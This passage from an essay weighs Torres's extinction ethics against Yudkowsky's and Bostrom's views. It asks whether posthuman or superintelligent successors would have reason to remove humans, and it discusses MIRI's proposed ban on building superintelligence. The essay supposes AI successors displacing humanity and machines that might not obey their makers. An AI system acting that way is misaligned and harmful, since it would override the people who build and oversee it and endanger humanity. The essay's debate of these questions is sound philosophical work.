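That last step is doubtful. By Bostrom's figures, successors who left humans the whole Milky Way would give up about one reachable star in two billion, so scarcity would be a reason to remove us only if they refused to give up anything at all. Yudkowsky's remarks are also milder than Torres's summary of them. He does imagine clearing the humans off Earth and leaving it as a park, but he attributes the park to people's "sentiment", and he sees a case for letting anyone now alive keep an unenhanced mind. He does question whether it would be ethical to go on having ordinary human children. If everyone shared that doubt and stopped having them, our species would end without anyone being killed, much as in Parfit's story of the people who chose to live for a thousand years.

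Such an ending is awkward for Torres. On an equivalence view, there is nothing bad about an extinction that involves no suffering and no early or unwanted death, yet Torres also writes that we should value our species "as an end in itself". The qualifications to the equivalence view may allow for valuing the species in this way. Torres could also reply that the change would not be voluntary, because a few companies would build the successors and everyone else would be pushed aside without having agreed to it. That objection does not depend on a theory about the value of species, and it applies equally whether or not the machines obey their makers.

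It also affects what a campaigner should tell the public. MIRI's hope of eventually building superintelligence is public, but few people who read only the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would guess it. Torres and MIRI could support the same ban now, but if researchers later announced that they had solved alignment, MIRI would want to lift it and Torres would want to keep it. A supporter who had joined to protect her children would then have to decide whether she wanted them to have posthuman successors.
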